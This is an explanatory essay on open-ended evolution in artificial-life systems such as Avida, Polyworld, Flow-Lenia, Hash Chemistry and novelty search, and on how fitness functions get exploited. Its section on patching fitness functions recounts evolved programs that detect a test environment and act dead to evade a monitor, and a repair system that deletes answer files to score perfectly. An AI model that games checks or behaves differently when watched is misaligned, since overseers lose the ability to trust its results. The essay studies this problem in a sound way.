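Most of the harmful steps before EQU reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these, step 110, broke NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, and the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed step 110 in the first program that could perform EQU, it lost the ability, so a mutation that was very harmful when it arose was necessary for EQU. They found the same pattern in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

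A single mutation completed EQU in 19 of the 23 populations, but it relied on a lot of existing code. In the traced lineage, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Selection had preserved these shared instructions because the simpler functions were already rewarded with processor time. When only EQU was rewarded, selection did not preserve them.

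The main lesson for someone building a world is that new machinery can evolve when useful intermediate stages are rewarded. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could build on simpler, useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer for a biologist, but a builder still has to find the intermediate stages and decide how much to reward each one. The experiment also never removed between three and seven of the eight simpler functions, so it doesn't show how large the gaps between rewarded stages can be.

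### When the list runs out

The traced lineage performed all nine functions from step 306 onward. After that, its programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently, because the list contained no other functions to reward.

A designer can extend the list with a rule that generates logic functions instead of writing each entry by hand. There are 256 possible functions of three inputs and more than 4 billion of five, so such a rule could supply a population with new tasks for a very long time. But every entry would still be a logic function, so a program that evolved a way to detect its neighbours would gain nothing from it unless the ability also helped it copy itself. The list therefore limits the kinds of machinery that rewards can encourage, even if it never runs out in practice.

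### Why shortcuts come first

Most tasks are harder to check than logic, and a creature can often score well without the ability the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. The foods changed from one generation to the next, so a network could not inherit the answer. But the program always alternated food and poison. Some networks evolved almost no connections and scored highly by ignoring what the food looked like and reversing their last response.

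A score is a single number, so it gives selection no way to prefer the intended mechanism over a shortcut that earns the same amount. The shortcut also tends to arise first if it needs fewer mutations. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, provide formulas for comparing the two. Suppose that a shortcut needs one mutation and raises fitness by *s*<sub>1</sub>, while a mechanism needs two and raises it by *s*<sub>2</sub>. Lineages that go on to succeed then start at these rates per generation:

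shortcut: *N*μ × 2*s*<sub>1</sub>

mechanism: *N*μ × *p*, where *p* = −δ + √(δ<sup>2</sup> + 4μ*s*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *N* is the population size, μ is the chance of each of the two required mutations, and δ is the fitness lost by a creature that has only the first. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate.

In Avida, *N* = 3,600. Each instruction has a 0.0025 chance of being miscopied, and one error in 25 produces a particular replacement, so μ = 0.0001. Suppose the shortcut raises fitness by 10% and the mechanism by 20%. For a mechanism that needs three mutations, the same formula gives the wait if the two-mutation value of *p* replaces 2*s*<sub>2</sub>.

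| What has to evolve | Average wait if intermediate stages are neutral | Average wait if each intermediate stage costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, one mutation | 14 generations | 14 generations |
| Mechanism, two mutations | 310 generations | 7,000 generations |
| Mechanism, three mutations | 2,100 generations | 7 million generations |

The shortcut arises first in nearly every run, even though it is worth only half as much. In the easiest case for the mechanism, with two mutations and a neutral intermediate stage, a lineage that successfully leads to the mechanism has about a 4% chance of starting before the shortcut's. That lineage then takes roughly another 150 generations to acquire the second mutation. By then the shortcut has usually spread through much of the population, which makes the mechanism a smaller improvement. If creatures have to give up the shortcut to get the mechanism,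 the intermediate stage lowers fitness by about 10%, so the longer waits in the last column apply.

The waits would be much longer still if each mutation had to take over the population before the next could arise. *The waiting time for m mutations* (2008) explains that one individual can accumulate all the necessary mutations before any of them has taken over, which geneticists call stochastic tunnelling. The formulas above allow for this. It happened at Avida's step 110, where only two programs had the harmful mutation when one of their offspring acquired EQU.

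Rewarding intermediate stages greatly shortens the wait. If each of the three mutations raised fitness by 10%, the population would wait about 14 generations for each one, plus the time it took to spread. This helps explain why EQU evolved in 23 populations when all the functions were rewarded and in none when only EQU was.

Population size also matters. Ochs and Desai found that medium-sized populations are the most likely to take the immediate gain. In a small population, a harmful first mutation can spread to every member by chance. A very large population has so many carriers of the first mutation that one is likely to acquire the second. A builder with spare computing power could therefore try a larger population, although this would not help if the shortcut brought as much reward as the mechanism.

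### Patching the fitness function

Experimenters usually change the score to stop rewarding a shortcut. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes the cycle that often follows. A fitness function that looks sensible produces an unwanted result that makes sense only in hindsight. The experimenter fixes the function, but the new one may have a different loophole that needs another fix. Sims's falling creatures and Krcah's towers are examples.

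Charles Ofria went through the cycle in Avida when he wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates, which meant stopping them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues report that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked dead during the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

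Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The tasks sped up replication, and programs had evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the tasks in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage while the programs ran, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

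In simulation, as Lehman points out, a failed attempt uses little more than the experimenter's effort and some computing time. Patching often succeeds under these conditions. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores programs by how many tests they pass. One "repaired" sorting program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it counted as sorted. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and every other program received perfect scores. Researchers closed these loopholes and eventually got working repairs. Ellefsen and colleagues solved their problem by presenting the foods in random order.

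Patching a fitness function does not always work. William Punch and a group of physicists tried to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated another physical law. They then ended the collaboration. Nobody knows how common such failures are, because researchers usually fix or abandon a bad fitness function before there is anything to publish.

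The experimenter also has to notice the problem. Ofria knew that replication rates should stay level, and an empty list is obviously not a repair. It is harder to recognise a shortcut in a world meant to produce organisms that nobody has imagined. Patching depends on knowing what success should look like, so it is a reasonable method for a short list of well-understood tasks.

### Evolving eyes

A more recent study, *What if eye...?* (Tiwary and colleagues, 2025), used task rewards to evolve eyes in virtual creatures, and these look much more like an animal's organs. Every population began with variants of a creature that already had one eye, containing a single photoreceptor. Parolari (2026), in *Una inteligencia artificial recibió un mundo vacío y terminó inventando criaturas*, an article for Gizmodo en Español, reported that nobody had designed the eyes that evolved, but said the creatures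 had started without vision.

An evolutionary algorithm changed the eyes from one generation to the next, with 16 creatures per generation. Each creature started with an untrained neural network and learned to use its eyes by trial and error. Its fitness was its average score over six trials after training.

There were two main tasks. In Navigation, creatures scored points for moving quickly away from their starting position in a maze, and lost points for touching walls. In Detection, they had to find a "food" sphere among "poison" ones that differed only in the direction of their stripes. They gained 10 points for reaching food, lost 10 for reaching poison and lost 2 for touching a wall. They also gained points for getting closer to the food, so partial success was rewarded, as in Avida.

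The navigation task produced seven eyes spread around the body, with four photoreceptors each, while the detection task produced two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each. Tiwary and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

The researchers then tested lenses on creatures whose eyes had evolved for Detection. When only pupil size could change, the pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which made the image sharper but darker. In a second version, they switched on genes for a lens after 30 generations. Performance fell at first because the lenses had random shapes, but the lenses later evolved to focus light, and the pupils became larger again. According to the preprint, *What if Eye...?* (2025), the median creature without a lens never scored above 10, which meant it had not found any food. With a lens, the median passed 18 by generation 130, which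 meant it was finding food reliably.

The researchers had decided a lot of this in advance:

| Feature | Supplied by the researchers | Left to evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A sphere with outward-facing eyes around its middle and left-right symmetry | Number of eyes and how widely they are spread |
| Retina | Ready-made photoreceptors | Number of photoreceptors in each eye |
| Optics | An adjustable pupil, and a lens described by a grid of 16 numbers and a refractive index | Pupil size, lens shape and refractive index |
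| Behaviour | The training method and the rewards | Nothing inherited, since each creature learned its own behaviour |

The tasks narrowed the outcome further. Creatures that could not see the direction of the stripes could find food only by luck, so Detection rewarded sharp vision almost by definition. The software also produces a perfectly focused image when the genes for the pupil and lens are switched off. Those genes were probably off in the first experiment, where only the number and arrangement of eyes and photoreceptors could evolve. If so, the forward-facing "camera" eyes had perfect focus before any lens evolved.

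The study is still good evidence that different tasks favour different eyes, which is the kind of question Tiwary and colleagues designed it to answer. The focusing lens also improved on its random predecessors, and nothing in the code required it to be symmetrical. But most of the changes were new values for features already on the researchers' list, which Banzhaf and colleagues would call variation. EQU is less striking to look at, but it is better evidence of new machinery, because Avida had no gene for it and the programs that evolved it had to assemble it from instructions that could not perform it alone.

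## Rewarding complexity itself

A list of tasks can reward only the abilities its designer thought of. Rewarding complexity seems to avoid this limit, because a designer can measure the complexity of a brain or a world without knowing what it is for. For the same reason, the reward doesn't depend on whether the complexity is useful.

### Neural complexity in Polyworld

Yaeger usually relied on implicit selection in Polyworld, but in a few runs he used neural complexity as the fitness function. He reports in *Polyworld Movies* that complexity grew to roughly three times the highest level in an earlier set of runs under natural selection. The creatures' behaviour changed over time, but they never paid much attention to food.

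The measure was a simplified version of one that Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman had developed for brains. One way to write it is

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *H*(*X*<sub>*i*</sub> | the other neurons)

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network's activity, which is high if the network goes through many different patterns. The sum is the uncertainty that remains about each neuron when one knows what all the others are doing. Subtracting it leaves the variety that the neurons share. Three neurons that are either on or off can show how this works:

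| Behaviour of the three neurons | *H*(*X*) | Sum of remaining uncertainty | *C*(*X*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| All fire together, at random times | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two fire at random, and the third fires when exactly one of them does | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Noise scores zero and firing in unison scores low, which is an improvement on compressed size. But the formula contains nothing about food, eyes or movement, so the network in the last row would score 2 bits even if it weren't connected to the creature's body.

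Reproduction also depends less on behaviour when there is a fitness function. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) explains that when a Polyworld population cannot sustain itself, the program keeps a list of the highest-scoring creatures and mates pairs from it, so a creature on the list doesn't have to find a mate.

Yaeger's comparison has a weakness. The creatures selected for complexity lived in a world with a different layout from the earlier runs, where food moved around and barriers slowly grew between the patches. Natural selection had also done poorly there, so the reward may not be what made the creatures ignore food. But tripling their complexity clearly didn't help them find it.

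Yaeger and colleagues found that natural selection increased neural complexity under some conditions and held it steady under others. This makes sense if extra complexity only sometimes helps organisms survive and reproduce. A fitness function that always rewards complexity selects for more of it even when it has no other benefit.

### Multi-scale path divergence

*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) proposes an explicit formula for scoring the motion of a whole world, meant to replace objectives that rely on a neural network's opaque evaluations. The score is high when the parts of a world behave differently from one another and the amount of difference changes over time.

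The calculation follows many small parts of the world, such as cells or particles. In Flow-Lenia, where matter flows continuously, it follows tracers that drift along with the matter. It has four steps:

1. Divide the run into windows of time. In each window, record how every part moves or changes over a fixed interval. These records estimate the part's local transition law, meaning the probabilities of what it will do next.
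2. Measure the distance between the laws of each pair of parts and take the average. This is the window's heterogeneity.
3. Pool all the moves in the window, deal them out to the parts at random, and measure heterogeneity again. Subtract the result, which is the difference that chance alone would produce.
4. List the heterogeneity of the windows in order. Average neighbouring windows to get a coarser list, average again to get a still coarser one, and compare each list with the next.

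If a fraction *p* of the parts follows one law, the rest follow another, and the distance between the laws is *D*, then heterogeneity in step 2 is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*D*. It is zero if all the parts follow the same law and highest if they are split evenly between the two laws.

The score for each comparison in step 4 is

(sum of squared differences between the two lists) / (sum of squares of the finer list + a small constant)

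and the final score is a weighted average of these. The division means that a world gets no credit just for having large differences between its parts. The constant prevents tiny differences from producing a large score.

Suppose a run has four windows, the comparisons have equal weight, and the constant is small enough to ignore when there is any heterogeneity:

| Heterogeneity in the four windows | Single windows compared with pairs | Pairs compared with the whole run | Score |
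|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A uniform world, in which every part follows the same law, gives the top row and scores zero. A constant world can have large differences between its parts, but it also scores zero because averaging doesn't change a list of identical numbers.

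With this kind of averaging, a single burst of heterogeneity in an otherwise uniform run, as in the bottom row, gets the maximum possible score of 0.5, however long the run is. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues acknowledge that collisions and other brief local events can raise heterogeneity without any wider change in the world. A population selected on this score could therefore evolve one well-timed disturbance instead of a long history of change.

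In tests on artificial motion, the score worked as intended. Still particles scored zero, and both random motion and a single moving blob scored close to zero. Two groups with different fixed velocities had high heterogeneity but a low score. The score was much higher when particles changed direction at different times, and highest when a blob split into groups that moved apart. It stayed low when all the particles changed direction at once, because the change never made them differ from one another for long enough to raise the score.

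### What the tests on simulated worlds found

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues then used three kinds of world, mainly Flow-Lenia. The second kind, Life-like automata, varies the Game of Life's rules for when cells are born and survive. In the third, Particle Life++, a small neural network sets the forces with which coloured particles push and pull one another.

| Finding | Flow-Lenia | Life-like automata | Particle Life++ |
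|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized worlds score higher than random ones | 9 of 10 runs | Yes, after scoring every rule | 7 of 7 groups |
| States with more heterogeneity have more varied futures | 10 of 10 runs | Yes, after small changes to the board | Not established |
| Early disruption has larger lasting effects in optimized worlds | 8 of 10 runs | Not tested | 6 of 7 groups |

The top row mainly shows that a search can raise the score. For the automata, the researchers scored all 262,144 possible rules and compared the best one with random rules, so the best was bound to score at least as high. In Flow-Lenia, they tested the optimized rules with the same starting states and random events used in the search. Changing only the random events could alter a run as much as changing the rule, so a high-scoring rule might score much lower in a new run.

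In Particle Life++, random settings often produced worlds where the particles hardly moved, so the researchers added a reward for average heterogeneity to get the search started. The particles also tended to return to the same state after a disturbance, so more heterogeneous states did not lead to more varied futures.

The bottom row is about frustration, a term from physics for competing interactions that keep a system from settling into one equilibrium. Some physicists regard it as a basic property of living things. To test for it, Akhtyrchenko and colleagues temporarily divided Flow-Lenia into isolated blocks, or shuffled blocks of Particle Life++, and checked whether the later history differed by more than random variation. The results were in the expected direction, but the *p*-values were 0.055 and 0.063, and they describe the evidence as underpowered.

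The researchers dropped two other claims. One was that the score would identify the timescale at which parts take on stable, distinct roles, which the experiments did not confirm. The other was that optimizing the score would produce worlds as rich as those found with neural-network objectives. They found no workable way to measure this, and preliminary comparisons of the two kinds of score were inconclusive, so there is no evidence yet that the formula is a better objective than the neural networks it is meant to replace. They also used a neural network trained on images to compare futures in Flow-Lenia and Particle Life++, but kept it out of the score.

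None of these tests shows that new organisms evolved. The search changed a world's rules and kept those that scored well, which could produce livelier worlds even if nothing inside them reproduced or inherited a new mechanism.

### Selecting whole Petri dishes

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) also selected whole worlds, but measured complexity afterwards instead of including it in the score. Its worlds are Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata, grids on which several neural networks compete for territory. Each network takes the cells around the ones it occupies as input and proposes changes to their values, some of which act as attack and defence. The networks with the strongest combination of attack and defence have the most influence over a cell. As they compete, the networks keep learning how to occupy more of the grid.

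Left alone, such worlds often freeze, turn into noise, or are taken over by a single network. Berdica and colleagues therefore ran 30 worlds side by side for 500 rounds. After every fifth round, the program replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. Each copy inherited the trained networks and the current state of the grid.

The score is the sum of two numbers:

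- Novelty is the average distance between a world and the eight most similar entries in an archive of past worlds, using statistics such as how much territory each network holds and how fast it changes hands.
- Visual diversity is how different a world looks from the other worlds at the same moment, according to DINOv2, a neural network trained on images.

The average score fell at first, then rose steadily. The worlds produced spirals, gliders, shape-shifting masses with stable borders, and clusters that sent out small groups of cells to colonize distant areas. The original version with fixed settings mostly produced noise, and a random search over settings found some regular cycles.

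The added measures gave favourable results. At least two networks coexisted in almost every frame the researchers analysed. Effective complexity averaged about 0.21. This measure multiplies the grid's normalized entropy by one minus its compression ratio, so perfect order and pure noise both score zero.

However, the second figure doesn't rule out noise in which some networks are more common than others. If the normalized entropy of such a grid is 0.7, an ideal compressor can shrink it to 70% of its size, and 0.7 × 0.3 is also 0.21. The images are better evidence of structure than the number. Berdica and colleagues also report strong selection for faster learning and for smaller batches of training data, which make learning noisier. They see this as protection against stagnation, and it may well be, but it is also an easy way for a world to keep changing, and the score rewards change.

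### Definitions that simple systems satisfy

Some systems meet a definition of open-endedness without any search for loopholes. In an early example from 2000, according to Channon, Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure called "cpx" and then showed that a trivial system satisfied the definition. Channon's example of bit strings that keep getting longer illustrates the general danger.

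Arend Hintze made a similar point with a working model in 2019. Its agents all start at the centre of a grid, and each agent's genome is a list of moves (left, right or forward). Agents earn points for each square they cross, but the more agents cross a square, the fewer points each one gets.

For example, suppose ten agents cross the same square and each gets a tenth of a point. If one of them has an extra move that takes it to an empty square, it gets a full point there. Its descendants inherit the move and soon crowd that square too, so the next improvement is a different path or a longer one. Agents can keep gaining points by changing their paths as long as there are more to try.

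Hintze measured complexity as the compressed size of the genome, and diversity as the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both grew exponentially, but a random walk of the same length would score at least as well on compressed size. Hintze argued that the model met all the requirements for open-ended evolution proposed in several publications, but admitted that the agents' behaviour was underwhelming. He concluded that researchers should look for better definitions of complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

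In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) argued that Hintze had misread some of the requirements and, more seriously, had mistakenly treated complexity as the goal. Tierra's programs were complex and diverse early on, and a higher standard for complexity would not explain why Tierra then stalled.

Taylor attributes the limits of Hintze's model to its mechanisms. The evaluation of an agent can change because it depends on where other agents go, but the rules for reading a genome and for reproducing are fixed. Each gene has a fixed meaning, and the world has no physics through which a combination of genes could do something new. A longer genome therefore describes only a longer walk, which Taylor calls exploratory novelty. He contrasts this with Sims's creatures, whose genes describe bodies that interact with simulated physics.

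Hintze is right that the model exposes bad measures, since its complexity and diversity scores both rose while nothing interesting happened. But Taylor's explanation is more useful to someone building such a model, because better measures would only reveal the problem. Solving it would take a world in which genes can acquire new uses.

### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry rewards organisms for something arbitrary, yet they still grow. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) introduced the original model, in which particles of different types lie scattered over a flat space. The program picks a group of nearby particles, calculates its hash, and uses the result to decide whether to copy the group, delete it or leave it alone.

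The hash doesn't favour large groups on average. There are just many more of them, so the very best scores nearly always belong to large groups. If each of *m* possible groups has a random score between 0 and 1, the best is on average *m*/(*m* + 1). With 1,000 types of particle, this gives:

| Particles in the group | Possible groups | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 0.999998 |
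| 3 | 167,167,000 | 0.999999994 |

Sayama calls this a cardinality leap because combining parts greatly increases the number of possibilities. A population that has found the best single particle can still improve by trying pairs, then groups of three, and so on. Control experiments confirmed that selection caused the growth.

The original model was slow, and its growth was somewhat limited. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed space and let randomly chosen groups compete directly. Complexity, measured as the size of the groups that reproduced, then grew with no apparent bound, but diversity was low.

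Size overstates complexity here, because the particles in a high-scoring group do nothing together that would count as new machinery. *OPEN-ENDED ARTIFICIAL EVOLUTION* reports a similar result in Tierra, where organisms became larger but no more complex when selection was neutral about size. With a hash, even a small mutation gives a completely new score, so a good group passes on no partial solution for its descendants to improve. In Avida, by contrast, EQU could evolve because simpler functions used some of the same code.

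### When large patterns win by being large

In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe a later version in which each organism is a connected pattern of cells on a grid. The program picks two occupied cells at random, hashes the pattern each belongs to, and copies the winner over the loser, with some mutations and cell deaths.

In runs of this version on larger grids, pattern size depended on grid size. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, typical patterns stayed at two or three cells throughout 20,000 steps, although new kinds of pattern kept appearing. On wider grids, a single pattern often grew to tens of thousands of cells and filled about 65% of the space. As patterns grew on these wider grids, their average hash score tended to fall.

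The giants succeeded because of how the program chooses contestants. If *N* cells are occupied, a pattern of *s* cells takes part in a contest with probability

1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>

which is about 2*s*/*N* for a small pattern. With 10,000 occupied cells, a pattern of one cell takes part in 0.02% of contests and a pattern of 100 cells in about 2%. Larger patterns therefore have more chances to copy themselves. If both chosen cells belong to the same pattern, it copies itself without needing to beat anyone.

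In small worlds, the edge of the grid limited this feedback by cutting off any part of a copy that extended beyond it. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on the smaller grids.

They also changed how patterns interact. Limiting contests to nearby patterns encouraged larger ones. Letting the result of some contests depend on which two patterns competed produced more kinds of pattern, because relationships could become circular, as in rock–paper–scissors. The number of kinds was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way, and patterns stayed small when all of them did.

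Horiguchi and Sayama regard the gap between the hash score and actual success as a feature of the model. They argue that minimal models, which have fewer built-in mechanisms than most evolutionary systems, let researchers isolate the cause of a behaviour. The experiment with joined edges supports this argument, since separating a sampling rule from an edge effect would be much harder in Polyworld. They also say that the hash is only a convenient stand-in, which a language model or another judge could replace.

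This supports studying minimal models, but it is weaker support for treating them as examples of open-ended evolution. Hash Chemistry shows that a growing space of possibilities can keep selection going, and that organisms can become enormous when the rule for choosing contestants unintentionally rewards size.

### Can a fixed measure detect a new kind of novelty?

Most of the examples so far are false positives, in which a measure rises without new machinery. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham address the opposite error, in which a measure misses new machinery. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model that describes it, and therefore any measure based on that model. They conclude that researchers should try to understand the mechanisms of open-endedness, not just quantify it.

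*Open-Endedness* (2016), like the scheme of Banzhaf and colleagues, classifies novelty relative to the observer's current model. A measure based on a creature's speed and size can register new values of either, but if creatures start exchanging signals, it registers the signals only if they affect speed or size. Adding a measure of signalling solves the problem until another kind of novelty appears that the measures don't cover. In *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, Stepney (2021) applied a model of open-endedness to itself, which expanded the concept further.

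Stepney and Hickinbotham worked through an example in Stringmol, a world of self-copying strings that evolve defences against parasites. As Channon and colleagues explain, the pair began with generic measures, mainly a measure of evolutionary activity, and then developed measures for particular innovations they had found. The pair expect any study of open-endedness to need this second stage.

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues accept the point but still propose a new measure. It is high when a network of on-off switches keeps entering different long-lasting cycles, and zero when the network stays in one cycle or never repeats itself. They acknowledge that the measure as they use it cannot capture a change in which variables matter, because they fix the list of switches in advance.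 *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites the disagreement over definitions as a reason to seek concrete definitions and robust metrics.

The argument is right about measures of specific traits, but it is weaker against measures of persistence. Genes have to build a signalling organ, and if the organ is useful, those genes will last. Activity statistics can detect their success without a definition of a signal, provided that the chosen components include the genes. Channon supports the activity test by citing Stout and Spector's failed attempts to fool it. Those failures are evidence against false positives, but they provide little evidence about whether the test misses novelty.

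The argument also concerns the long run. Most simulated worlds stall long before they outgrow a sensible set of measures, so those measures still work for them. Measures invented after watching a run have their own weakness, because an observer who looks long enough will find something that is still increasing. A new measure is more convincing if the experimenter tests it on runs that were not used to design it.

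A builder should judge a run by measures it was not selected on, and should also look at the organisms. These measures should not always rise and fall with the score. If the score is compressed size, the assembly index is a poor check, because both rise with the same kinds of disorder. For Yaeger's complex brains, how much food the creatures found would have been a good check.

Experimenters can sometimes understand evolved organisms by watching them, as Yaeger did, but the later networks in Geb were too complicated to understand. In such cases, an experimenter can remove one part at a time and see which abilities disappear, as Lenski and colleagues did to find the instructions needed for EQU.

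## Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Task lists and complexity scores both reward progress along a scale the designer chose. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley instead proposed rewarding creatures for behaving differently from earlier ones. They argue that a score can be a bad guide even if nobody has found a loophole in it.

### Deception

Sometimes the only way to a goal leads away from it at first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they have to push their fingers further in, which seems to make things worse.

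A fitness function is deceptive if following it leads to a dead end. Suppose robots in a maze score higher the closer they finish to the exit. A robot that drives into a blind alley next to the exit scores well. A mutant that turns back to look for another route scores badly and leaves no offspring.

Deception differs from proxy gaming because only a robot that reaches the exit, which is the intended goal, gets the top score. But the score doesn't reward the stages on the way, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones. One example is the harmful mutation that came just before EQU in Avida.

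A designer can reward only the stepping stones they know about. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score for progress toward it helps guide the search. This is plausible, because a designer who knew every stepping stone to an ambitious goal would have much less need for evolution.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced an algorithm that ignores the goal:

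1. Run each creature and describe its behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot stops.
2. Compare this description with those of the rest of the population and those in an archive of past creatures. The creature's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours.
3. Let the most novel creatures reproduce, with mutation.
4. Add a creature to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

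As a formula, the novelty of creature *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> is its nearest neighbour, μ<sub>2</sub> the next nearest, and so on. The archive discourages the population from going back to behaviours it has already tried. In the first experiments, *k* was 15. The program lowered the threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% if more than four creatures got in during that time.

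For a small example, take four robots in a corridor. The exit is at position 8, but a wall blocks the corridor just after position 7, and the only way round starts at position 0. The archive contains two earlier robots, which stopped at 5 and 7. With *k* = 2, the scores are:

| Robot | Stops at | Distance from exit | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
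| B | 6 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

A fitness function based on distance from the exit would choose A, which is stuck against the wall. Novelty search chooses D. If the threshold is 2, D also enters the archive. In the next round, a robot that stops at 2 can score at most 1.5, while one that reaches 0 can score up to 3.5. Selection therefore pushes the robots toward the way round the wall, though it would push them just as hard in that direction if there were no route there.

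### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm in two mazes with misleading blind alleys. Each robot could sense walls and the direction of the exit, and had 400 time steps to reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. The conditions differed only in how robots were scored, and one condition assigned scores at random. Each condition had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze.

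| What was rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations needed | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | – | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than choosing them at random.

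The 2011 paper added a harder problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The robot had only two sensors, which registered when a foot touched the ground. Novelty search described each robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was rewarded. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling scores better than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

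Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than using an objective. They designed the mazes to be deceptive, so its success shows mainly that it can cope with deception. Walking is a more convincing test because many other researchers have worked on it. However, those researchers usually help evolution, for example by forcing the legs to move symmetrically, and Lehman and Stanley gave it no such help. Novelty search was also less consistent than searching with an objective, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

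### Why novelty might lead to complexity

Novelty search doesn't reward complexity, but Lehman and Stanley expect complexity to increase anyway because there are only so many simple behaviors. A walking robot can fall over in a few different ways. Once the archive contains them all, the robot can be novel only by staying up for a while, which requires a better controller. NEAT strengthens this effect by trying small networks first.

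The experiments offer limited support for this. The networks that solved the medium maze had 24.6 connections on average under novelty search and 66.7 under the fitness function. For the walking robots, the averages were 87.5 and 272.9. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search climbs "the ladder of complexity" more efficiently, because it finds a solution before the networks get large. Finding smaller networks is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show that complexity would keep growing in a longer run.

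The argument also depends on the search running out of simple behaviours. In the 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley suggest evolving a checkers player by rewarding it for losing in new ways, until the only new thing left is winning. But there are far more ways to lose at checkers than any search could try, so this could work only if play is described so coarsely that most of them count as the same.

Even when complexity grows, the result may be dull. Long after the first robot has found the exit of a maze, a search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that an observer would find this underwhelming, and conclude that "functional complexity alone is not interesting".

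### Novelty without new abilities

The easiest way to game novelty search is to find a direction in which there is always more room. Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls. A robot could then be novel by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and search with the fitness function solved it in 2, so opening the maze removed nearly all of novelty search's advantage.

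Random behaviour is another possible shortcut. Suppose a description has *d* numbers, and each varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. Two runs of the same creature will then typically be about

σ√(2*d*)

apart. With 400 numbers and σ = 1, this is about 28. An erratic creature that repeats itself would therefore look more novel than a reliable one that changes a single number by 20.

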